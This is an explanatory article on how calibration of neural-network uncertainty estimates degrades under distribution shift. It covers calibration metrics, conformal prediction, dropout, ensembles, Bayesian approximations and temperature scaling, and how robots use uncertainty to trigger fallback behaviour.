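# How neural network uncertainty estimates lose calibration under distribution shift

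## Calibration, distribution shift and fallback in robots

Calibration is the agreement between a predictive model's confidence and how often its predictions are right. If a calibrated image classifier labels a thousand pictures with 80% confidence each, about 800 of the labels are correct. Calibration matters most when a machine acts on the confidence, as when a car brakes or a drone breaks off a delivery. Much of the perception and prediction in such machines now uses neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that a training procedure fits to examples. Engineers usually check the networks' calibration on in-distribution data, which comes from the same source as the training data. Conditions in use often differ from those that produced the training data, for example when night falls or a hospital buys a new scanner. This difference is called a distribution shift.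 Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of methods under shift and found that good calibration on in-distribution data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data.

A classifier with K classes ends in K raw scores. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, and the confidence of the prediction is the largest of these. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

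$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The probability on the left is an average over a population of inputs. Strictly, then, no network is calibrated in itself. It is calibrated for some population, and the same network with the same weights can be badly calibrated for another.

Overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, so it can grow while confidence falls if accuracy falls faster. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) gave models a video, a sound and a text that all depicted the same thing, such as a barking dog, and then replaced one of the three with material about something else. On the computer-generated clips, the average confidence of VITA-1.5, a model that processes all three kinds of input, fell from 93.1% to 88.1%, while its accuracy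 fell from 87.1% to 77.3%. Its overconfidence therefore grew from 6.0 to 10.8 percentage points, even though its confidence moved in the right direction.

### Measuring calibration

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into M groups of similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences with weights for group size:

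$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

If 600 of 1,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 400 have a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.

If the 400 predictions had been right 80% of the time instead of 60%, the ECE would still be 0.07, because the formula discards the sign of each difference. As *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out, the ECE therefore does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. The direction matters for a robot because underconfidence causes needless stops, while overconfidence causes accidents. The estimate also depends on the choice of groups and is biased in small samples.

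A more basic limitation is that a useless prediction can have a perfect ECE. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a small example. Inputs come in two equally common kinds, and an event follows 90% of inputs of kind 1 and 10% of inputs of kind 2. A model that ignores its input and always gives the event a probability of one half is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time, but its predictions give the user no information about any particular case.

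Researchers therefore also report proper scoring rules, which are penalties whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster gives the true probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the rest. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. With two classes, a forecast of 0.8 for the wrong class gives a Brier score of 0.64 and a log loss of 1.61. At 0.99, the Brier score rises to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while log loss, which has no maximum, rises to 4.61. Ovadia and colleagues note that log loss can overemphasize extreme probabilities, so a few confident mistakes may dominate the average.

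For a yes-or-no event, the expected Brier score splits into three parts:

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = E[(S-C)^2] + E[(C-Q)^2] + E[Q(1-Q)].$$

S is the forecast, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. C is the true frequency of the event among all inputs that receive the same forecast, and Q is its true frequency given the full input. The term with S − C measures miscalibration, the term with C − Q measures the information in the input that the forecast leaves out, and Q(1 − Q) is noise that no model with these inputs can remove. For the constant forecast in the example, the terms are 0, 0.16 and 0.09, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A forecast of 0.9 for kind 1 and 0.1 for kind 2 would also be calibrated, but would score 0.09. Two methods can therefore differ in Brier score without differing in calibration, because better discrimination also lowers the score.

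### Intervals and conformal prediction

Robots often need to estimate a continuous quantity, such as a distance or an angle, and the uncertainty is usually expressed as a prediction interval. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, call intervals perfectly calibrated when coverage equals the target, for instance 90%. Coverage below the target means the model is overconfident. Like the ECE, coverage does not show whether predictions are useful, since very wide intervals can reach any target.

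Split conformal prediction is a way to set the width so that coverage comes with a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest version:

1. Split the data in two, and train the model on one part only.
2. On each of the m examples in the other part, the calibration set, compute the absolute error of the model's prediction.
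3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, where α is the tolerated rate of misses.
4. For a new input, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the position is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 centimetres, every interval extends 4 centimetres to either side of the prediction. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are sorted together, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, though a poor model will have wide intervals.

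The argument does require exchangeability, which *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines as the condition that no reordering of the examples changes their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this condition, but a distribution shift generally breaks it. Suppose a new camera doubles every error in the example above. The interval still reaches 4 centimetres, so it now covers only cases whose error would have been under 2 centimetres with the old camera, and the procedure does not detect the change. Researchers have adapted conformal methods to some kinds of shift. Even without shift, the guarantee is an average over inputs, so coverage can be 90% overall but much lower on, say, wet roads.

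### Noise and lack of knowledge

A confidence of one half can have two different causes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give both answers even odds, as with the coin, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word. Uncertainty from noise in the outcome is aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge is epistemic. A single softmax confidence mixes the two. The mixture may be harmless when a system must act at once, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the distinction matters when the system can refuse, delay or gather information, as a robot with a fallback can.

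By the textbook definition, more data reduce epistemic uncertainty, but the definition doesn't specify where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this matters. In Young's example, all training inputs come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals one hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. No number of training examples from region 0 reduces the uncertainty about the label in region 1, but one labelled example from region 1 removes it. In a less extreme version, the labels in region 1 are noisy and a small fraction η of the training data comes from there. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to 1/η, so if a condition appears once in 10,000 examples, it takes on the order of 10,000 examples before the data begin to help. Unlike the labels in region 0, daytime pictures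 surely carry some information about driving at night, but a fleet that records another million sunny miles may still learn very little about driving in fog.

### Kinds of shift

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) sorts shifts by what changes and illustrates them with a delivery drone. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that connects them to labels stays the same. For example, a vision model that has seen only daytime images may be flown at night, when pedestrians look different but should still be labeled as pedestrians. In a concept shift, the rule changes. As the drone's actuators wear out, the same command produces a different motion, so a model of the drone's dynamics makes errors even on inputs that look familiar. In a label shift, the classes keep their appearance but change in frequency, as when a pedestrian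 detector is moved to a country with more pedestrians on the street.

Inputs that belong to none of the training classes need to be evaluated differently. Ovadia and colleagues, for instance, showed photographs of house numbers to networks whose ten classes were all animals and vehicles. Softmax distributes a total probability of one over those ten classes whatever the picture. Because every label is wrong, comparing confidence with accuracy makes little sense, and experimenters instead check whether confidence is low.

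Covariate shift can break calibration even though the rule relating inputs to labels stays the same. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example with two kinds of input, the constant forecast of 50% was calibrated because both kinds were equally common. If kind 1 comes to make up 80% of inputs, the event happens in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, and the 50% forecast is far too low. Forecasts of 0.9 for kind 1 and 0.1 for kind 2 would have stayed calibrated under any mixture. Real networks fall between these two cases. They discard some of the information in the input, and they have had no examples from which to learn the rule for inputs far from the training data. Even separate forecasts for each kind offer no protection against concept shift, in which the rule itself changes.

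No method can stay calibrated under every shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data cannot be estimated without assumptions about the shift, even with full knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs. A procedure that gives the right estimate under covariate shift gives a wrong one under label shift, and vice versa. Because a calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy, a network that stayed calibrated under every shift would provide the estimate that this result rules out. In practice, average confidence tends to exceed accuracy under shift, as it does on the shifted test sets in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021).

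How well a method holds up therefore has to be tested on particular shifts. Some experiments use synthetic corruptions, such as blur or noise added to test images at graded strengths, which let researchers control how strong the shift is. Others use natural shifts, which are closer to the conditions a deployed system encounters, though several things usually change at once. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested networks on mammograms from different scanners and on tissue slides with different staining. Gustafsson and colleagues included satellite images from African countries absent from the training data.

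### The fallback trigger

Guo and colleagues motivate calibration with the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle-detection network is not confident. A fallback trigger switches to a safer controller, stops the robot or hands control to a person when an uncertainty score crosses a threshold. If the score doesn't cross the threshold when it should, the fallback is never used. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) gives a vacant road shoulder as an example of a fallback for a car and an empty flat roof for a drone. Fallbacks can also be dangerous. A drone that lands wherever it is may come down in trees or on a road, so the controller in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adjusts the normal flight to keep a safe landing area within reach.

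A hypothetical robot acts on its network's prediction when confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise hands over control. In training conditions, 90% of inputs meet the threshold, and 2% of the predictions on those inputs are wrong. After a shift, 75% meet it, and 20% of those predictions are wrong. The figures per 1,000 inputs are as follows.

| | Training conditions | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
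| Handovers to the fallback | 100 | 250 |
| Predictions that pass | 900 | 750 |
| Wrong predictions that pass | 18 | 150 |
| Unflagged errors, as a share of all inputs | 1.8% | 15% |

Under shift, the robot appears more cautious because it hands over two and a half times as often, but more than eight times as many errors reach the motors. Its trigger would pass a test that checks whether confidence drops and handovers rise under shift, but it would fail a calibration check. Every accepted prediction has a confidence of at least 0.9, so if those confidences were calibrated, no more than 10% of the accepted predictions would be wrong in the long run. In fact 20% are wrong, so the accepted predictions are overconfident by at least 10 percentage points on average.

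Whether a different threshold could fix the problem depends on the confidence scores of the 150 errors. Suppose they all fall between 0.90 and 0.95, and the 600 correct predictions lie above 0.95. Then the score still ranks wrong predictions below correct ones, and only the threshold needs to change. Raising it to 0.95 removes every error but adds 150 handovers. Suppose instead that the errors are spread evenly, so that 20% of predictions are wrong at every confidence above 0.9. Raising the threshold then discards correct and wrong predictions in equal proportion. To bring unflagged errors back to 1.8% of all inputs, the robot would have to act on only 9% of inputs and hand over the other 91%.

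A trigger therefore needs a score that ranks bad predictions as more doubtful than good ones, and a threshold that is still right after the shift. Either can fail without the other. Even if the ranking stays intact, an engineer has to find out that the threshold should now be 0.95. That normally takes labelled examples from the new conditions, which aren't available when the shift arrives.

### Ranking and calibration

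Research on selective classification, in which a classifier may abstain, examines how well scores rank predictions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real scores with a perfect ordering, in which every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one. With such an ordering, a classifier that is right on 80% of inputs could act on only those 80% and make no errors. This literature calls the share of inputs on which the model acts "coverage", but Gustafsson and colleagues call it the prediction rate, which avoids confusion with the coverage of intervals. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

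A strictly increasing rescaling of the score changes its calibration but not how it ranks inputs. If every confidence is squared, 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.7 becomes 0.49, but their order stays the same. A trigger with a threshold of 0.81 on the squared score therefore accepts exactly the same inputs as one with a threshold of 0.9 on the original. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that, in general, any threshold rule on a score rescaled in this way is also a threshold rule on the original score. Recalibration of this kind can make a confidence of 0.9 correspond to 90% accuracy, which helps when an engineer chooses the threshold by its meaning. However, it cannot give the robot any new tradeoff between handovers and errors.

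Temperature scaling, the most common correction, is a partial exception. It divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one fitted number, the temperature, before the softmax. With three or more classes, this can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, because each confidence also depends on the scores of the other classes. For example, one input might have probabilities of 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, and another 0.51, 0.49 and almost nothing. At a temperature of 2, the top probability of the first falls to 0.48 while that of the second stays at about 0.5, so the second now has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot find such effects small in practice. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three different networks but left their distance from the perfect ordering largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five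 separately trained networks, which can reorder predictions more freely, reduced that distance the most.

Shift damages the ranking of predictions by confidence as well as their calibration. When Rabanser and Papernot applied increasingly severe corruptions to a simpler set of photographs, the networks' rankings fell further short of the perfect ordering. The same problem appeared in cancer detection on tissue images from a hospital system not in the training data. A robot with this problem is like the hypothetical one whose errors are scattered among its most confident predictions, and choosing a better threshold recovers only part of the performance lost to the shift.

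## 2015 to 2018: dropout, ensembles, Bayesian approximations and temperature scaling

Most of the methods that later studies tested under shift were introduced or came into wide use between 2015 and 2018. Their developers hoped that a network would make confident predictions on inputs like its training data and uncertain ones on unfamiliar inputs, so that a person or a simpler system could handle the uncertain cases. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) suggested that a post office could pass a letter to a human sorter when its network's reading of the zip code was uncertain.

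Softmax confidence alone can increase as inputs move away from the training data. Suppose a classifier separates two classes by a single measurement x, its training data lie between −1 and 1, and the gap between its two raw scores is 2x. Softmax turns that gap into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) for positive x. This is 0.88 at x = 1, the edge of the training data, and 0.99995 at x = 5, where there were no training examples. Many other functions would fit the training data about as well and give very different scores at x = 5, but a single network's confidence does not reflect that variation.

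### Distributions over weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The distribution before training is the prior, P(w). The training data D turn it into the posterior, P(w | D), which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. To make a prediction, the network averages over the posterior:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, w)\,P(w \mid D)\,dw \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \mid x, w_t).$$

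Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of practical size, so the methods approximate it by averaging over T sets of weights, $w_1$ to $w_T$. They differ mainly in how they obtain these sets.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. In the version by Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, every weight has its own bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training minimizes

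$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,P(w)\bigr] - E_{q}\bigl[\log P(D \mid w)\bigr].$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term therefore penalizes departures from the prior, and the second penalizes a poor fit to the data. Each training step works as follows:

1. For every weight, draw a random number ε from a standard normal distribution.
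2. Set the weight to μ + σε, with σ = ln(1 + e^ρ). The number ρ can take any value, but σ is always positive.
3. Run the network with these weights on a batch of training data and compute the objective.
4. Move every μ and ρ a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The method doubles the number of parameters, and Blundell and colleagues report that each training step took about twice as long as a step with dropout. Predictions also take more computation, because the network runs once for every set of weights in the average.

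The prior made a considerable difference. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a Bayesian network with 1,200 units per layer had an error rate of 2.04% with a plain Gaussian prior and 1.32% with a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, compared with 1.88% for an ordinary network of the same size. This comparison measured accuracy rather than calibration, and it involved no shift because the test digits came from the same collection as the training digits. Blundell and colleagues examined unfamiliar inputs by fitting a wavy curve to noisy points and looking at the predictions where there were no points. The ordinary network's intervals shrank to almost nothing there, while the Bayesian network's grew wider. The result is encouraging, but the problem had only one input and readers must judge the plot by eye. Blundell and colleagues also acknowledge that variational methods are known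 to underestimate uncertainty.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way. David MacKay's 1992 doctoral thesis is the usual reference for its use in neural networks. The method treats the trained weights w* as the peak of the posterior and fits a bell curve around that peak:

$$P(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(w^*, H^{-1}), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log P(w \mid D)\,\big|_{w = w^*}.$$

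The Hessian H describes how sharply the posterior falls away from its peak in each direction. The variance is small in directions where the posterior falls sharply, because the data constrain the weights tightly there, and large in flat directions, where many values fit about equally well.

In a model with a single weight w, more data reduces the variance. Suppose a robot measures a fixed distance N times, with a standard error of 1 metre per measurement, and w is its estimate of that distance. With a flat prior, H equals N and the variance is 1/N, so the standard deviation is 0.32 metres after ten measurements and 0.01 metres after ten thousand.

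H has a row and a column for every weight. For a network with a million weights, that is a trillion entries, which take up about four terabytes at four bytes each, and the method also requires inverting H. Practical versions therefore keep only part of the matrix, such as its diagonal, or treat only the last layer as uncertain.

In a problem with two classes, a common further approximation gives the confidence without any sampling. If m is the gap between the raw scores at the trained weights and s is the variance of that gap under the bell curve, then

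$$P(y = 1 \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/\sqrt{1 + \pi s/8}}}.$$

With m = 4, the confidence is 0.98 if s is zero and 0.77 if s is 25. The Laplace approximation can therefore lower a network's confidence without changing its predicted label. Far from the training data, the size of this reduction depends on whether s grows fast enough to offset the growth of m. The bell curve also describes only the weights around one solution, and networks with quite different weights may fit the data equally well.

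### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, a random selection of a network's units is set to zero, so no unit can rely too heavily on particular others. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training and rescale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network T times with different units missing and averages the outputs. For a single continuous output, the variance of the prediction is

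$$\operatorname{Var}(y) \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^{\,2} - \Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t\Bigr)^{2}.$$

The constant τ⁻¹ represents noise in the data and is the same for every input. The other two terms together give the variance of the T outputs, so only that variance can change when the input is unfamiliar.

This is justified because ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, minimizes an objective of the same kind as Blundell and colleagues'. Here q is a distribution in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero, and the network approximates a deep Gaussian process, a type of probability distribution over functions. A network already trained with dropout needs no further training, but each prediction requires T runs. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw smooth plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate, and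 they note that the runs can be done in parallel if the hardware allows.

Two of their tests went beyond the training conditions. In one, networks learned from about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and then continued the series. All the predictions were poor far from the data. With dropout switched off, the network predicted a senseless value with high confidence, whereas Monte Carlo dropout gave a similar value with a wide interval. The interval kept growing with distance from the data in networks with rectified linear units, whose output can grow without limit, but stayed bounded in networks whose units level off. The behaviour on unfamiliar inputs therefore depended on the choice of unit, which the training data did not determine.

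In the other test, a network trained on MNIST classified twelve images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. It labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. On the middle images, the softmax outputs of the 100 runs were scattered over almost the whole range from zero to one, so anyone looking at the scatter would have known not to trust the label. The rotation is a synthetic shift, but a single digit can't show how often predictions at a given confidence are right. Gal and Ghahramani's numerical comparison on ten regression datasets contained no shift, because it used random splits of the same data.

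### Osband's objection

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data accumulate. In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread from dropout at a fixed rate may not shrink. Repeating every example in a dataset the same number of times does not change the average training loss for any setting of the weights, so the best weights stay the same. Because the dropout rate is also fixed, the network's outputs are spread as widely as before.

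For example, if the robot that measures a distance again has a model with a single weight w, and dropout switches w off half the time, the output is either w or 0. Training cannot change the output of 0, so it sets w to the average measurement, say 4 metres. The outputs are then 0 and 4 metres with equal probability, and their standard deviation is 2 metres whether the robot has taken ten measurements or ten thousand. A real network has many units and its outputs vary much less, but the dropout rate still affects how much they vary, no matter how large the dataset is.

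The usual reply is that the dropout rate can be learned. The variational objective sums the fit term over all the examples but counts the penalty for departing from the prior only once, so more data favour a narrower distribution over the weights if training can adjust its width. Later versions of dropout make the rate adjustable for this reason. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) describe a version in which Gaussian noise replaces the random zeros and the rate is a learnable parameter, although they kept it fixed in their own experiments. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation, but point out that there is no guarantee of how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference.

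The objection is narrow because the lemma concerns the repetition of a whole dataset, and Osband and colleagues themselves call it somewhat contrived. It undermines the use of the spread of dropout outputs as a measure of how much the network has left to learn, but the outputs can still vary more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, as they did in the carbon dioxide test. An engineer who wants to use the spread in a fallback trigger has to find out from data what a spread of a given size means.

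### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, dropped the attempt to approximate a posterior. A deep ensemble consists of M ordinary networks, five by default, and the recipe is short:

1. Give each network different random starting weights.
2. Train each one separately on all the data, in a different random order, with a proper scoring rule such as log loss as the objective.
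3. Average the predicted probabilities with equal weights.

The method also has an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples, each altered slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. Its benefit varied between datasets and shrank as the ensemble grew.

Older ensembles often relied on the bootstrap, in which each member trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the data. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their networks worse. Random initial weights and random ordering of the training data made the members differ enough without it.

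An ensemble of M networks needs M times the memory and computation of a single network, in training and in use, though the members can run in parallel. Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the log loss fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten, and the error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1% and then 18.7%. The test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs.

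Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested networks on classes absent from their training data. They gave letters to networks trained on MNIST digits, photographs of animals and vehicles to networks trained on house numbers, and the rest of ImageNet to networks trained only on dogs. In the first two tests, ensembles spread probability more evenly across the classes than Monte Carlo dropout did, and dropout assigned nearly all of it to one class for some of the unfamiliar images. On a mix of digits and letters, where every prediction for a letter was necessarily wrong, dropout had low accuracy even among its most confident predictions, and the ensemble's confident predictions were much more accurate.

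These are large shifts, and they matter for a robot that may encounter a kind of object it was never trained on. Results on them do not show how calibration changes when a familiar object looks slightly different, as in rain or through a new camera.

### What disagreement adds

For a continuous quantity, each member of the ensemble predicts both a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The variance of the averaged prediction has two parts:

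$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{mean of the variances}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}},$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means. If two members place an obstacle at 10 and 14 metres, each with a variance of 1, the total is 1 + 4 = 5. If both place it at 12 metres, the total is 1.

Each ensemble member learns to predict variance from its errors on training inputs. These predicted variances can represent noise in the training data, but nothing in training makes them large on unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble therefore detects unfamiliar inputs mainly through the variance of its members' predicted means.

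Classification has a matching formula. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and is zero when one class has all the probability. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of the members' predictions $p_m$, then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\bigl[p_m\,\|\,\bar{p}\bigr].$$

The first term is the members' average uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. Researchers commonly interpret these as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) used this division to choose which data to collect. The interpretation is safest near the training data, because elsewhere the members' noise estimates may also be wrong.

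The table applies the formula to two members and two classes, A and B.

| Probability of A, member 1 | Probability of A, member 2 | Members' average confidence | Ensemble's confidence | Members' average entropy | Disagreement | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

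Averaging lowers confidence only in the last row, where the members prefer different classes. For any number of members and classes, the ensemble's confidence equals the members' average confidence if they share a top class, and is lower if they do not. If five networks all give a cyclist a 99% probability of being a road sign, so does their ensemble. An ensemble therefore helps under shift to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

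Osband and colleagues worried about this kind of false agreement. In a task where no action has yet earned a reward, every member may learn to predict zero reward even in situations the training data don't cover. They therefore add a second network with fixed random weights to each member, and train the original network so that the sum of the two outputs fits the data. The members' predictions then agree where there are data, but tend to differ elsewhere because of the random networks. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure reproduces exact Bayesian inference if the training data are also perturbed with suitable noise, but there is no such proof for deep networks.

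### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues corrected a network's confidence after training, rather than trying to represent what it had failed to learn. They had found that newer, more accurate networks were often worse calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, a 5-layer network with a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images rose.

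For raw scores z and a temperature T, temperature scaling gives the confidence

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The predicted label stays the same, because dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which is highest. The engineer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples the network was not trained on. A standard solver finds it in about ten steps, which take a fraction of a second. In use, the method adds one division per score.

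This single number reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections did no better overall on the image datasets. One that fitted a full matrix to the scores raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%, because it had too many parameters for the number of held-out examples. Temperature scaling did not help on one dataset, a set of news articles where the ECE was already below 1%.

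None of these tests contained a shift. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution, and temperature scaling depends on that assumption. Suppose a two-class classifier has a gap of 3 between its raw scores on every input and is right 80% of the time. Its original confidence is 95%, and a temperature of 2.16 lowers it to 80%. If fog then reduces accuracy to 60% but leaves the gap at 3, confidence stays at 80%. Lowering it to 60% would require a temperature of 7.4, which can't be found without labelled examples from the fog.

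Temperature scaling also works with methods that average several predictions, which can be miscalibrated too. Laves and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout was miscalibrated, and divided the logits from every run by the same temperature before averaging. The temperature is still fitted to data from before the shift, but disagreement between the runs can respond to the shifted data.

### Two early robots

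Roboticists took up these ideas quickly. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, built a system that slows a robot down when its collision predictions are uncertain. They wanted a drone or a toy car to learn from its own collisions without wrecking itself. A small network takes the current camera image and a planned series of movements and produces a score f, which a logistic function L turns into a probability of collision. The system estimates the uncertainty of f by combining the bootstrap with dropout. It then computes a deliberately pessimistic probability,

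$$\tilde{P} = L\bigl(E[f] + \lambda\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}\bigr), \qquad L(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

and charges each plan $\tilde{P}$ times a constant times the square of the speed, on top of a cost for straying from the task. The robot carries out the first movement of the cheapest plan, takes a new image and plans again.

If the average score is −3, for example, the probability of collision is 5% when the networks agree. With a standard deviation of 2 and λ = 2, it rises to 73%, so fast plans receive a large penalty. Halving the speed divides the penalty by four, so the robot can still choose slow plans. The penalty therefore makes the robot cautious without a separate safety controller. Kahn and colleagues add the uncertainty before the logistic function because that function flattens out near 0 and 1, where it would hide even large differences between the networks.

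In simulation, a drone had to fly at 0.5 metres per second past a single cylinder. During training, it collided at lower speeds when the system took uncertainty into account. Flying slowly everywhere could have the same effect, so Kahn and colleagues also replaced the uncertainty with a constant. Small constants did not make the drone safer, and a large one made it safe but far too slow. This control is the study's best evidence that the uncertainty carried information about the drone's surroundings.

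The gains were less consistent on real machines. A drone with λ = 2 had substantially fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty, especially at high speed, but it took longer to approach its target speed and performed worse at the end. The toy car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and did about as well at its task, though this figure comes from only two training runs per setting. The real machines could use only five bootstrap networks, compared with 50 in simulation, because the computation had to run in real time.

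Kahn and colleagues counted crashes while the robot was learning in one place, and the unfamiliar inputs were views it had not yet encountered there. They did not test a trained robot in a changed environment. They recognized this gap, warning that overly optimistic uncertainty estimates could lead to catastrophic failures. A year later, Lütjens, Everett and How included a shift in their test, using dropout and the bootstrap in a simulated robot that keeps a more careful distance from pedestrians who behave in unfamiliar ways.

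In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) doubted that ensembles, the bootstrap or dropout would give accurate uncertainty on inputs very different from the training data. Their robot steers with a neural network and also has a separate autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder usually reconstructs familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly. When the reconstruction error is high enough to classify an image as novel, the robot stops using the steering network and reverts to a cautious behaviour that does not depend on the training data.

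In familiar types of environments, the robot drove 50% faster than it did with the cautious behaviour alone. In the new types of environments where Richter and Roy demonstrated the system, the robot fell back on that behaviour and safely collected images for further training. Unlike Kahn and colleagues' experiments, this demonstration tested the fallback under natural shift.

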